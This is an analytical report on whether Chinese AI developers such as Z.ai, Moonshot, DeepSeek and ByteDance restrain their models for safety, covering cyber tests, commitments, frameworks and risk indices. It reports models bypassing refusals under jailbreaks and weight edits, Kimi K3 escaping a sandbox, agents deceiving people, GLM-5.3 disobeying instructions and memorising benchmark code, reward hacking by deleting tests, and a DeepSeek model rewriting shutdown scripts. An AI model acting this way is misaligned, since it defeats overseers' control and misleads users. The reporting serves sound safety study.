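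Anthropic followed on 29 September with tests of the model's abilities and safeguards. It ran 410 attempts on ExploitBench and counted only complete attacks, so its figures are much lower than Z.ai's score, which includes partial credit. GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times (12%) and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 56 times (14%). Z.ai had compared GLM-5.3 with the newer Mythos 5, which scored much higher on Z.ai's scale.

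On another Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 of 100 tasks. GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 did not do so in any of them. Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find new flaws in a browser and combine them into a working attack. This took about a day, with less than an hour of human attention.

GLM-5.3's safeguards did poorly. The model refused a direct malicious request, but it cooperated in 64% to 100% of cases when Anthropic tried different ways around the refusal. The 100% figure came from a modified copy of the weights. On two of three sets of harmful requests, modifying the weights reduced the refusal rate from above 90% to about 3% on one and 2% on the other. Other developers had published their own modified copies within days of the launch.

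Anthropic competes with Z.ai. It sells access to closed models, so it would benefit if governments restricted open ones, and its report compares GLM-5.3's safeguards unfavourably with those of its own products. Anthropic also called for governments to test capable models independently, including GLM-5.3's successors. Still, its capability results broadly match CAISI's, and it would be unlikely to publish a test in which a free Chinese model nearly equalled Mythos Preview if it only wanted to make itself look good.

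In October, the security research firm Irregular reported testing the officially released GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The strongest closed models did much better, completing 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, though those tests were separate and not identical.

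Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 often remembered the original code in tests where it had to find flaws that the researchers had planted in open-source code. This contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A high score for finding flaws may therefore partly reflect memory. In a separate test, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did. This disobedience is closer to the worry about loss of control than anything in Z.ai's announcement, which dealt with misuse.

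Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's findings, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The closest thing to a reply is its earlier argument, from August, that developers of open-source software and small security teams need advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed providers should not control them. This is a serious argument for publishing the weights, since attackers may get such tools anyway, but it doesn't explain what the two weeks of safety work achieved.

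### Moonshot's limits on Kimi

Moonshot may have held back a capability without delaying a model. Concordia AI reported that it curbed Kimi's usefulness for offensive cyber operations. Kimi K3 did have offensive capabilities when UK AISI and CAISI tested it in July, and its safeguards did not prevent it from trying to develop attacks. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

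How strong a sign Moonshot's limits are depends on how it imposed them:

- A filter on Moonshot's own service is cheap and easy to reverse, and has no effect on people who have downloaded Kimi K3.
- Training a new model to refuse attacks would come with the weights, but users could remove it.
- Leaving cyberattack skills out of a new model would be the hardest limit to undo, and the most expensive, because many of the same skills are useful for ordinary programming.

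An outsider could distinguish these by rerunning the July tests on the next Kimi model. If it refused more often but was just as capable once testers got around the refusals, Moonshot would have improved its safeguards. If it scored below 32% on ExploitBench while its general coding scores rose, Moonshot would probably have given up something customers wanted.

Reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox concern a different danger from criminal misuse, because a model can escape without a criminal asking it to. These reports are hard to compare with the incidents at American companies. By September, Reuters had identified at least 20 studies in which agents powered by Chinese models deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions, but it found no evidence that these agents had escaped their operators' control. The reports about Kimi K3 and Reuters' finding could both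 be true, because a model can leave a sandbox while its operators are still able to shut it down.

Moonshot's response to the escape is better evidence of whether safety concerns restrain the company than the escape itself. Almost any company would repair a faulty test environment, if only to protect its own computers. It would be much stronger evidence of restraint if Moonshot stopped using the model internally, or postponed its successor until it understood the behaviour. It is unclear whether Moonshot did either.

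### Models that stay closed

Some Chinese developers never publish the weights of their best models, which reduces the risk, though the usual reason is probably commercial. ByteDance, for instance, was selling its strongest Doubao models only as a service in 2024, well before Chinese laboratories began talking publicly about models' dangerous cyber skills.

The best way to tell the motives apart is to look at who can use the closed model. A company that wants revenue will sell access to nearly everybody, while one that fears misuse will also restrict the service, for example by checking customers' identities or turning some away. Anthropic lets only vetted organisations use Mythos. Z.ai did something similar with its trusted access programme, but those restrictions became much less effective when it published the weights.

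A change in a developer's release policy would also be informative. If a developer had published every earlier model and then kept one closed after a bad test result, safety would be a plausible explanation, especially if it continued to publish models that passed. If it closed all of its models at once, including weak ones, money would be the more likely motive. The export rules proposed in October could make the motive harder to identify, because a developer might keep a model closed only to avoid needing a licence.

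### Cancelled models and abandoned training

No Chinese developer is widely known to have cancelled a model or stopped a training run on safety grounds, though one could have done so privately.

Z.ai could have limited GLM-5.3's cyber skills when it noticed that they were growing faster than expected as it expanded the post-training. It could have stopped and released an earlier version, or repeated the post-training without the cyber tasks it had chosen to include. Either would have been a much greater sacrifice than waiting two weeks, and outsiders could have seen the result in lower ExploitBench scores. Instead, Z.ai kept the capability, advertised it and published the weights on schedule.

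## Do Chinese developers keep and staff their safety commitments?

Chinese developers have kept some of the safety promises they signed, mostly those that overlap with work they would do anyway. No leading company appears to have made the promise that would restrain it most, to stop training or withhold a model if it reaches a test result named in advance. The clearest public sign of new investment in safety came in October 2026, when ByteDance's AI unit set up a department for severe risks and began hiring researchers. It is unclear whether that department can stop a release.

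### What the companies signed

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to decide in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous and what they would do if a model reached them. Z.ai was the only Chinese company among them. The organisers had approached others before the summit, and Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, writes that their absence did not necessarily mean a lack of interest. By early 2025, three Chinese companies had signed, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

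The Chinese commitments followed on 24 December 2024. Their 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Z.ai and MiniMax, and they agreed to:

- give resources to dedicated safety teams
- test their models rigorously, for example through red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses
- protect data better
- secure the software and hardware that their AI runs on
- be more transparent and allow outside oversight
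- advance research on frontier safety, especially for agents and robots

Singer notes that the Chinese text is more detailed than the Seoul one in places, with fuller requirements for securing data and critical infrastructure and a line on safety measures for open-source projects. But it gives much less attention to red lines, which are central to the Seoul commitments, so a company could keep all six promises and still release any model it liked. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government that wanted to show it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

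CAICT, whose industry alliance had organised the commitments, asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on what they had done, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used in safety tests. Concordia AI took this as a sign of serious intent. It is unclear which companies replied.

In July 2025, companies repeated the commitments under the name of CnAISDA, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek did not sign this second round. It may have objected to the new wording, or, as a small company, it may not have thought a second signature worth the trouble. Its first signature still stands, so its conduct since then is better evidence than its absence from the second round. AI Safety in China reported that 13 companies signed further commitments on agent safety in February 2026.

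These pledges could lead to binding rules even if companies do little to keep them. The alliance that organised them drew up recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, which Singer says became the foundation for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A regulator who wants to require red-teaming can now point out that most of the industry has already agreed to it. If these commitments also became law, the CAC could hold companies to them.

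### Which promises can outsiders check?

Two of the six promises, on data and infrastructure, are nearly useless as signs of constraint. Any company with valuable models will try to keep intruders out of its computers and won't publish the details.

The promise to test is easier to check, but it is also easy to keep. Before filing to offer a chatbot in China, a company must already test it on hundreds of questions it must refuse, so nearly every signatory can truthfully say that it tests for safety. An outsider needs to know whether the tests covered dangerous capabilities and whether the company published the results before or after releasing the model.

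Promises to do safety research are the easiest to check, because papers are public. In January 2025, for example, researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy published a method for supervising an AI that is more capable than its supervisor. They had two strong models debate a question and found that this helped a weaker model become a better supervisor. This is substantive work on a problem closely related to loss of control, and Alibaba funded it. But a few researchers can write such a paper without affecting what the company releases.

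An outsider could learn much more from a developer safety framework, because it would let them compare what a company does with what it said it would do. Suppose Z.ai had promised in January 2026 to withhold the weights of any model that completed more than 10% of the attacks in ExploitBench. When Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September, the model completed 12%. Z.ai would have had to explain why it had published the weights, or show that its own tests gave a lower figure. The same promise would have settled whether the company should also have withheld the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. Without a framework, Z.ai could wait until it had seen each model's scores before deciding what counted as too dangerous.

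### Performance company by company

Singer, Elmgren and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, has experts grade leading AI companies on their safety practices. Late that year, its *AI Safety Index* (2025) found no public safety framework from any of the three Chinese companies it graded (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud), though Z.ai said it was developing a plan for existential risk.

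| Company | Known commitments | Developer safety framework | Other evidence about severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | December 2024, but not July 2025 | None found in late 2025 | Work against reward hacking |
| Alibaba | December 2024 | None found in late 2025 | Research on supervising stronger models |
| Z.ai | Seoul and December 2024 | None found in late 2025, plan in development | Cyber test scores and the staged release of GLM-5.3 |
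| MiniMax | December 2024 | Unclear | Little public information |
| Tencent | December 2024 | Unclear | Its security researchers helped to evaluate GLM-5.3 |
| Moonshot | Unclear | Unclear | Reported limits on Kimi's use in cyberattacks |
| ByteDance | Unclear | Unclear | New department for alignment and severe risks |

Z.ai has changed the most since the AI Frontiers article. With GLM-5.3, it published scores for a dangerous capability, brought in outside evaluators and gave a safety reason for waiting. Those steps resemble what a company would do under the Seoul commitments, but they don't include the risk threshold that the commitments call for. It is also unclear whether Z.ai finished its plan for existential risk.

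The evidence on DeepSeek points the other way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gave it a failing grade overall, down from a D in December. The grade may have fallen because DeepSeek did less, the experts became stricter, or they expected more from a company whose models had improved. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed, and the institute concluded that inadequate safety was a global problem.

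The July edition also graded nine companies on their safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary lists the grades in columns without company names, but the columns seem to follow the companies' overall ranking. If so, Alibaba Cloud got a D- in this category and DeepSeek got an F. The D- doesn't prove that Alibaba had published a framework, because the grade combines four indicators and the experts could have given partial credit. In a separate category for existential safety, six of the nine companies got an F, and at least three of those six were Western, so an F there is weak evidence about China in particular.

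The 2025 edition did not cover Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent or MiniMax, which is why the table has so many gaps. Any of these companies could fill its gap by publishing a short document. A company that had already written a framework would have little reason to keep it private, unless the framework included a threshold that the company's next model was likely to cross.

State testing does not fill these gaps. In July 2025 CAICT published assessments of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, rating two high-risk and nine medium-risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The assessments help people choose a model, but they were mostly tests of how securely models write code, and developers had promised to do their own testing and be open about it.

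Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it has a written policy of promptly notifying a regulator if testing shows that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. The institute found that OpenAI had no written requirement to notify any outside body in that situation. So Z.ai seems to have a threshold after all, and a stricter rule than OpenAI's on this one point. But the threshold isn't public, and if GLM-5.3 had crossed it, only the regulator would have found out. Other Chinese companies may also have internal rules that they share only with officials. The lack of a published framework is therefore good evidence that a company has made no promise the public can hold it to, but weaker evidence that it has no rules.

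### A ready-made Chinese framework

One Chinese laboratory has published a full framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025, during the World AI Conference.

The framework uses two kinds of limit. A yellow line is an early warning that a model is gaining a dangerous ability, and a red line marks a risk that nobody should accept. Together they create three zones:

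- In the green zone, a developer can release the model in the normal way and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, it has to strengthen the safeguards and control who gets access.
- In the red zone, it has to suspend development, release or both.

A model that can explain published research on viruses but can't help a novice make a virus more dangerous would test below the yellow line, and its developer would release it. If the next version could solve some of the practical problems on which novices usually fail, the developer would have to add safeguards, restrict access and test again. If a later version could guide a novice through the whole process, the developer would have to stop. The framework is therefore much more demanding than the December 2024 commitments, which contain no requirement to stop.

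The two organisations also used the framework to analyse Chinese and foreign models, and published the results. The analysis covered strategic deception and other dangers that Chinese testers had largely neglected, and it used Inspect, the British government's testing software. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw this as evidence that China cares about the same risks as the West. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* objects that the Party's own definitions of safety make up a substantial part of the CAC's tests for Chinese models. Both can be right, because the laboratory and the CAC are different bodies.

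The framework's lead author is a state-backed laboratory, so the framework is limited evidence about companies. Unlike Moonshot or Z.ai, the laboratory doesn't depend on selling its models, so it has less to lose by promising to halt. It may also have wanted something to show the foreign experts at the conference. It can't impose the framework on anyone else. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to demand access to other developers' models before release, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's decision.

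Still, the framework removes an excuse for not setting red lines. Singer argues that ideas about governance need recognisably Chinese roots to gain lasting legitimacy in China. Before July 2025, a company could have said that red lines were a foreign idea and that writing its own would take months. Since then, it could have quickly adopted a Chinese text written with state backing. If a company such as Alibaba or DeepSeek publicly adopted the framework and accepted its red zone, that would be a much stronger sign than signing another general pledge.

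### Three jobs called safety

The word "safety" covers at least three different jobs, so a Chinese company may employ thousands of people in "safety" without employing anyone to work on severe risks.

Content moderators remove material that is illegal or politically sensitive. Today Headline reports in *ByteDance’s China head of content quality leaves amid stricter censorship requirements* that ByteDance has had a content quality team since 2017 and that the team oversees more than ten products. According to old job descriptions, machines could not spot some highly sensitive content. Chinese law makes platforms responsible for such content, so ByteDance would need moderators even if its AI never improved.

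Security engineers protect networks, customers' data and the company's models. Some of their work reduces severe risks, because a thief who steals the weights of a dangerous model can misuse it. But a bank needs much the same engineers, so hiring them doesn't by itself show that a developer is concerned about those risks.

The relevant safety staff test whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, train it to stay within its instructions, and look for signs that it deceives its operators.

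Language makes the three hard to separate even in work on AI models. When CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1, they found that 6% of its reasoning touched on sensitive categories and called this a new type of "content security risk". A team working on this risk examines a model's hidden reasoning, as a team looking for deception would, but its aim may be to keep forbidden subjects out of that reasoning.

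Department names can mislead as well. In August 2026 ByteDance reportedly created a top-level department for "AI data and safety", on the same level as Seed, its AI research unit. But the department grew out of a data team from 2023. Its work consists of finding, cleaning, generating and checking training data (TechNode, *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department*, 2026). Counting all its staff as safety researchers would badly overestimate how much ByteDance spends on severe risks.

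Z.ai is the only one of the seven companies with a public headcount for its safety staff. In 2025 it reported 20 to 30 full-time technical staff in three teams, for evaluation, safety and post-training, but chose not to disclose what each team was meant to do. The count may include people who don't mainly work on safety, because Z.ai also uses post-training to make its models more capable. All of GLM-5.3's gains in cyberattack ability came from post-training. If half of the 20 to 30 staff spend most of their time on ordinary improvements, Z.ai has perhaps a dozen people working on safety.

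No comparable figures seem to be public for DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent or MiniMax. Counting the names on safety papers is an unreliable way to estimate staffing, because some authors are students or university partners and some employees never publish. A company could settle the question by disclosing how many full-time employees work on each of the three jobs and how much computing power the severe-risk team gets.

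The share of computing power a developer gives to safety testing may be a better sign of its commitment than the number of safety staff. Several people at Chinese laboratories told Alvin Graylin, another contributor to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, that American chip controls undermine safety because they leave laboratories with less computing power for testing. This argument is convenient for people who want the controls lifted, but it is plausible, since a long test of an agent can use a lot of computing time. Still, companies decide how to divide the chips they have, and cutting testing before training is a choice about priorities.

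### ByteDance's new department

In October 2026 Seed told its staff by email that it was setting up a department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Its tasks include making agents safer and preparing for the risk that advanced models could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Yan Lin leads the department and reports to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*.

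Chinese laboratories had mostly left such work to their companies' compliance departments, and Seed is reportedly the first frontier laboratory in China to give it a separate department. This fits what Graylin heard in Shanghai in July, that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a legal obligation and gave little priority to loss of control. A compliance department checks whether a launch is legal, and no Chinese rule appears to require tests for dangerous capabilities, so it would have no reason to object to a model that passed the content tests but could help to make a weapon. A department inside the research unit can look for that danger and ask for changes while the model is still in training.

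The department took in Seed's existing Responsible AI team and some members of the team that works on chat models. It also plans to hire an initial ten researchers across Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. Seed was advertising nearly 100 jobs in the United States alone in early 2026, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance hiring for AI team in US*. Ten specialists could still do useful work, since a small team can find a serious flaw in a model. But hiring them would take a tiny part of ByteDance's budget, so the hiring alone is not a large sacrifice.

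ByteDance also said it would invest over the long term and give the team resources in line with its frontier-model research, as IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI* reports. The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* describes this as computing capacity comparable to what frontier-model teams get. That could mean as much computing power per researcher, which would be modest for a team of this size, or as much in total, which would require ByteDance to give up a large part of its capacity to train new models. The first is far more likely, and only a published figure could confirm the second.

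ByteDance may have had several motives for the announcement. AI agents had escaped from their test environments that summer, and UDN's *字節跳動成立AI安全部門 防AI代理失控* gives such escapes as background. ByteDance may also have been preparing for new rules, since the CAC had warned of similar behaviour a month earlier and officials were drafting a mandatory standard for agents. Seed gave a commercial reason, that safety and alignment now determine whether a company can use models on a large scale. A business won't let an agent handle its payments, for example, if the agent sometimes ignores instructions.

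The department still has some value as a sign despite that reason, because customers' worries can lead a company to do good safety work. Safety work that customers don't pay for would be stronger evidence. Few chatbot buyers will ask whether the model can help make a nerve agent. If the department publishes tests for that, or if Seed accepts a less useful model to reduce the danger, commercial demand would explain much less. The department also plans to work with outside testers, who could confirm such results. By early December, the department was too new to judge.

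### DeepSeek and reward hacking

In October, Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's efforts against reward hacking in agents. Reward hacking happens when a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent by giving it a point whenever a program passes a set of tests. The agent can earn the point by repairing the program, but also by deleting the failing test or writing code that recognises the test and prints the expected answer. Training strengthens whatever earned the point, so an agent that cheats successfully will cheat more often. A more capable agent will usually find more ways to cheat.

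Reward hacking matters for loss of control because the agent learns to satisfy a check and disregard its purpose. An agent that learns this thoroughly may also look for ways around safety checks, so research that prevents reward hacking makes a model easier to control.

It also makes the model better, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it as a sign. A customer who pays for a repaired program doesn't want a deleted test. In April 2025, well before its new department existed, ByteDance published a paper that treated reward hacking as a barrier to performance. The researchers compared three ways of giving rewards. Automatic checks of whether an answer was right resisted hacking best. A judge model that could see the correct answer came second, and a judge that could see only the best of several model-written answers came third. They reported large improvements in the trained models.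 (One of the paper's eight authors is called Lin Yan, but it isn't clear that this is the person who now leads the safety department, which is another reason to be careful with author counts.)

DeepSeek's commercial motive may be weaker than ByteDance's. Graylin reports that the company is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, so it has less reason to refine its models for paying customers. But it still wants capable agents, and an agent that cheats in training is less capable. DeepSeek would probably have done this research even if nobody there worried about losing control.

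DeepSeek's work would be stronger evidence of safety concern if it included research on cheating that doesn't improve the product. The company could test whether its agents hide their cheating from the people who monitor them, and publish the failures. It could also say what rate of cheating would make it postpone a model.

### Who can stop a release?

A safety team without authority can improve a model, but it constrains its company only if somebody acts on its warnings. Some foreign developers have published who has that authority. In late 2025, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer jointly made the decision to release a model, and the board of directors then reviewed their decision. At OpenAI, a safety advisory group made recommendations that the company's leaders could reject, but a board committee could reverse the leaders' decision.

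These arrangements are weaker than they may sound, because the people with the final say all belong to the company. xAI's framework was weaker still, because it did not define how the company made release decisions and allowed the benefits of releasing a model to outweigh the risks that a test had revealed. Even so, an outsider who read these documents would know whom to hold responsible.

Outsiders know much less about the Chinese companies. ByteDance has disclosed that Yan Lin reports to Wu Yonghui, who also runs Seed, the unit that builds the models. This could help Yan, since he can take a warning straight to the person who can change the training. It could also put his department at a disadvantage, because Wu has to weigh the warning against Seed's own launch. ByteDance could resolve most of the doubt by saying whether a release needs Yan's approval and whether he can appeal to someone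 outside Seed.

Z.ai's notification policy may give a regulator a chance to intervene, but the company has not made clear who inside it can refuse a release. The state's stake in DeepSeek might give officials another way to object, but there is no public sign that they have used it. At Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent and MiniMax, it is unclear even which executive is responsible for severe risks.

An organisation chart would be only partial evidence, because a company can give its safety head a veto and make sure he never uses it. A record of past decisions would be better. If a company disclosed just one or two cases in which its safety team had objected to a release, and what changed as a result, outsiders could judge whether the team's authority was real. CAICT could also help without any new law, by publishing what the signatories told it about their safety teams in March 2025 and asking them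 the same questions again.

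## Do independent tests find Chinese models becoming safer?

Independent tests find that some Chinese models have become better at refusing dangerous requests. But their dangerous capabilities have also grown, and the safeguards tend to fail when an attacker keeps trying. The tests show less progress on loss of control than on misuse.

Outsiders can test Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, though they may never learn who at the company can stop a release. If safety concern shapes how a company develops its models, their safeguards should improve at least as fast as their dangerous capabilities, even if the company has no visible rule or safety team. If the safeguards fall behind, either the concern is weak or the problem is too hard for the developer to solve.

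The companies publish few safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results at or before launch. The total presumably includes many small models that nobody would expect to help with weapons. But SemiAnalysis also found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. CAICT wrote in January 2026 that 18 companies had disclosed how they were carrying out their safety commitments, but outsiders can't learn how a particular model behaves from a description of a company's practices.

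### How a risk index works

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in November 2025. The platform's first report covered four areas of risk (cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control) in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia summarised the report in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*.

Concordia gives each model a capability score and a safety score. The cyber capability tests include a quiz about attacks, exercises in exploiting software flaws, and "capture the flag" contests, in which the model must break into a practice system. The safety tests check whether the model refuses harmful questions and whether it still refuses when testers try 31 ways of jailbreaking it. Concordia also tests honesty, because a model that lies about its abilities or intentions is harder to control.

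A risk index combines the two kinds of score, so a capable model with poor safeguards gets a high number. The example below uses invented scores and the simplest possible formula, and Concordia's own calculation may be different:

Risk index = capability × (1 − safety ÷ 100)

Suppose a model scores 85 on the cyber quiz, 65 on exploiting flaws and 30 on capture the flag, for an average capability of 60. It scores 80 for refusing plain requests and 60 for resisting jailbreaks, for an average safety of 70. Its index is 60 × (1 − 0.7), or 18. The developer then releases a stronger successor with slightly better safeguards, and somebody downloads the weights and trains away most of the refusals.

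| Model | Capability | Safety | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 70 | 18 |
| Successor | 80 | 75 | 20 |
| Successor with most refusals removed | 80 | 5 | 76 |

The successor refuses more than the original but has a higher index. Its safety score would have had to reach 77.5 to keep the index at 18. Safeguards keep pace with capability only if they improve enough to stop the index from rising, so a developer can truthfully call a new model its safest yet even when its safeguards have not kept pace.

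The testers set the threshold on such an index as a warning line. If they set it at 19, only the successor would cross it. Crossing it doesn't mean the model has hurt anybody or could complete a real attack, and no Chinese rule requires the developer to act.

### From November 2025 to July 2026

Concordia reported in its first edition that the highest risk index reached by any model had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Because this measure is a record high, it cannot fall, and it describes the riskiest models rather than the typical one.

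The risk indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then declined in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, but the biology index of Tencent's Hunyuan climbed steeply. Among American models, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude had stable, low indices in all four areas, while the loss-of-control index of xAI's Grok rose sharply.

The decline at three Chinese developers is what we would expect if safety concern were having an effect. It came before Xi's speech and the CAC's warnings of 2026, so those can't have caused it. But Concordia did not list loss of control among the areas where the three had improved, and overall protection was low. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 against jailbreaks. On one set of harmful biology questions, 15% of the models tested refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time.

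Concordia AI said in the headline of its report for the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, that misuse safeguards were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. The headline is about frontier models in general, not only Chinese ones. Still, it is some evidence against the view that official talk of human control was already shaping development, because loss-of-control safety is the area where progress had stalled.

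A more charitable explanation is that some dangers are easier to reduce than others. Developers know how to train a model to refuse a question about nerve agents, and they can check the result in an afternoon. Nobody has a comparably reliable way to make an AI agent accept correction during a long task. A company could therefore worry about both dangers and make progress only on the easier one.

Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026, two days after Xi's speech at the same conference. In its August update, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Both this and the good news from May about misuse safeguards could be true if capabilities grew much faster than safeguards.

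Part of the rise may also come from the choice of tests. In the year before the first edition, the best score on the cyber quiz rose 28%, from 68.9 to 88.0, while the best score on capture the flag rose 60%, from 25 to 40. If a tester replaces easy benchmarks with hard ones on which older models score close to zero, later models can multiply those scores without a sudden change in how dangerous they are.

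In the worked example, capability alone couldn't produce a severalfold rise in the index. If the original model's safety score stayed at 70, a capability score of 100 would raise its index only from 18 to 30. A much larger rise would need worse safeguards, a very low starting score or a different formula. The version 2.0 figures therefore shouldn't be treated as a continuation of the November 2025 series. A comparison would be much more reliable if Concordia reran the older models on the version 2.0 tests.

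### DeepSeek pays for a test

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, is probably the broadest recent test of a single Chinese model. It appeared on 26 November and covered harmful manipulation as well as the platform's four areas. Concordia designed and ran the tests, the two sides agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia compared the model with DeepSeek's 0424 version and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

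Concordia found the new model substantially safer than the earlier version. It was more likely to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, though it still did clearly worse on this than the other models. With guardrails on, it was at least as safe overall as the comparable open-weight models.

When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Adding guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

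DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best open and closed models in all five areas. For example, it could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. These results are reassuring, but they may not reflect restraint, because a less capable model is usually worse at dangerous tasks too. They would suggest restraint if the model matched its rivals at ordinary programming and fell behind only at attacks.

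In tests for loss of control, the model had limited ability to copy or improve itself. But it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails, and in 12% with them. Concordia warns that the model often recognised when it was being tested in this way. The true rate could therefore be higher, if the model behaved better because it thought it was being watched, or lower, if it treated the script as part of a puzzle.

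By commissioning the assessment, DeepSeek risked embarrassing results, which is better evidence of safety concern than signing a pledge. Concordia also offers consulting, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with possible clients, but it still reported an unflattering 40% rate of shutdown resistance. The timing is a bigger weakness. Judging by its number, the model dates from 13 August, so outsiders got the results more than three months later. DeepSeek would have given much stronger evidence of concern if it had asked for the test before publishing the weights and said which results would have made it wait.

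### Tests by Chinese institutions

Shanghai AI Laboratory first tested Chinese and foreign models against the yellow and red lines of its framework in July 2025. None crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the testers couldn't rule that zone out for biology and chemistry.

Later that year, researchers from the laboratory and two partners built PACEbench, a more realistic test of cyberattacks. In earlier benchmarks, a model often had to exploit one known flaw on one computer. PACEbench includes several computers and real defences, and the model isn't told which computers are vulnerable. AI Safety in China reports that the seven frontier models tested completed some of the simple tasks, did much worse when there were several computers, and never got past the defences. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a significant threat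 in real attacks, but that conclusion is now out of date, given what GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did in 2026.

The laboratory then added 17 complex scenarios to PACEbench when it updated its evaluations in 2026. The project's page, AI45Lab, lists seven areas of risk, including self-replication, fraud by groups of agents, and dishonesty under pressure. The researchers found that newer reasoning models were significantly better at persuasion than earlier generations. They also found that a model could learn to be dishonest about unrelated subjects if as little as 1% to 5% of its training data was contaminated. A developer could cause that by accident, which is a reason to test every new version even if the last one was honest.

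In November 2025, four months after its ratings, CAICT published the full results of its tests on 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The models had to write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code. CAICT checked whether they malfunctioned, for example by producing faulty programs, and whether they would help with malware.

Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to trick them. They resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for a malicious purpose. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable".

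These numbers are a useful baseline, but one round of tests can't show whether models are becoming safer, and CAICT included no foreign models for comparison. CAICT could fix both problems with little extra work by running the same tests on this year's models from the same companies and on a few American ones.

### Chinese and foreign models compared

Chinese models do seem to have weaker safeguards than the best American ones. In late 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker that includes a test of reward hacking in ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

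But the same tracker doesn't show a simple contrast between China and the West. The OpenAI and Anthropic models stayed honest in this test, but among other American models, Nvidia's open models were also among the worst, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Z.ai's poor results therefore don't prove that nobody in China worries about safety, any more than Google's prove that about the United States.

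Results from different testers are even harder to compare because, according to CAICT, the industry has no agreed methods, datasets or measures. AI Safety in China also reports CAICT's view that Chinese evaluations focus on whether models comply with Chinese laws and values, while foreign ones give more attention to frontier risks and malicious intentions. A Chinese model could therefore improve greatly on a domestic test without becoming harder to misuse.

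### Can a developer raise its scores without making its models safer?

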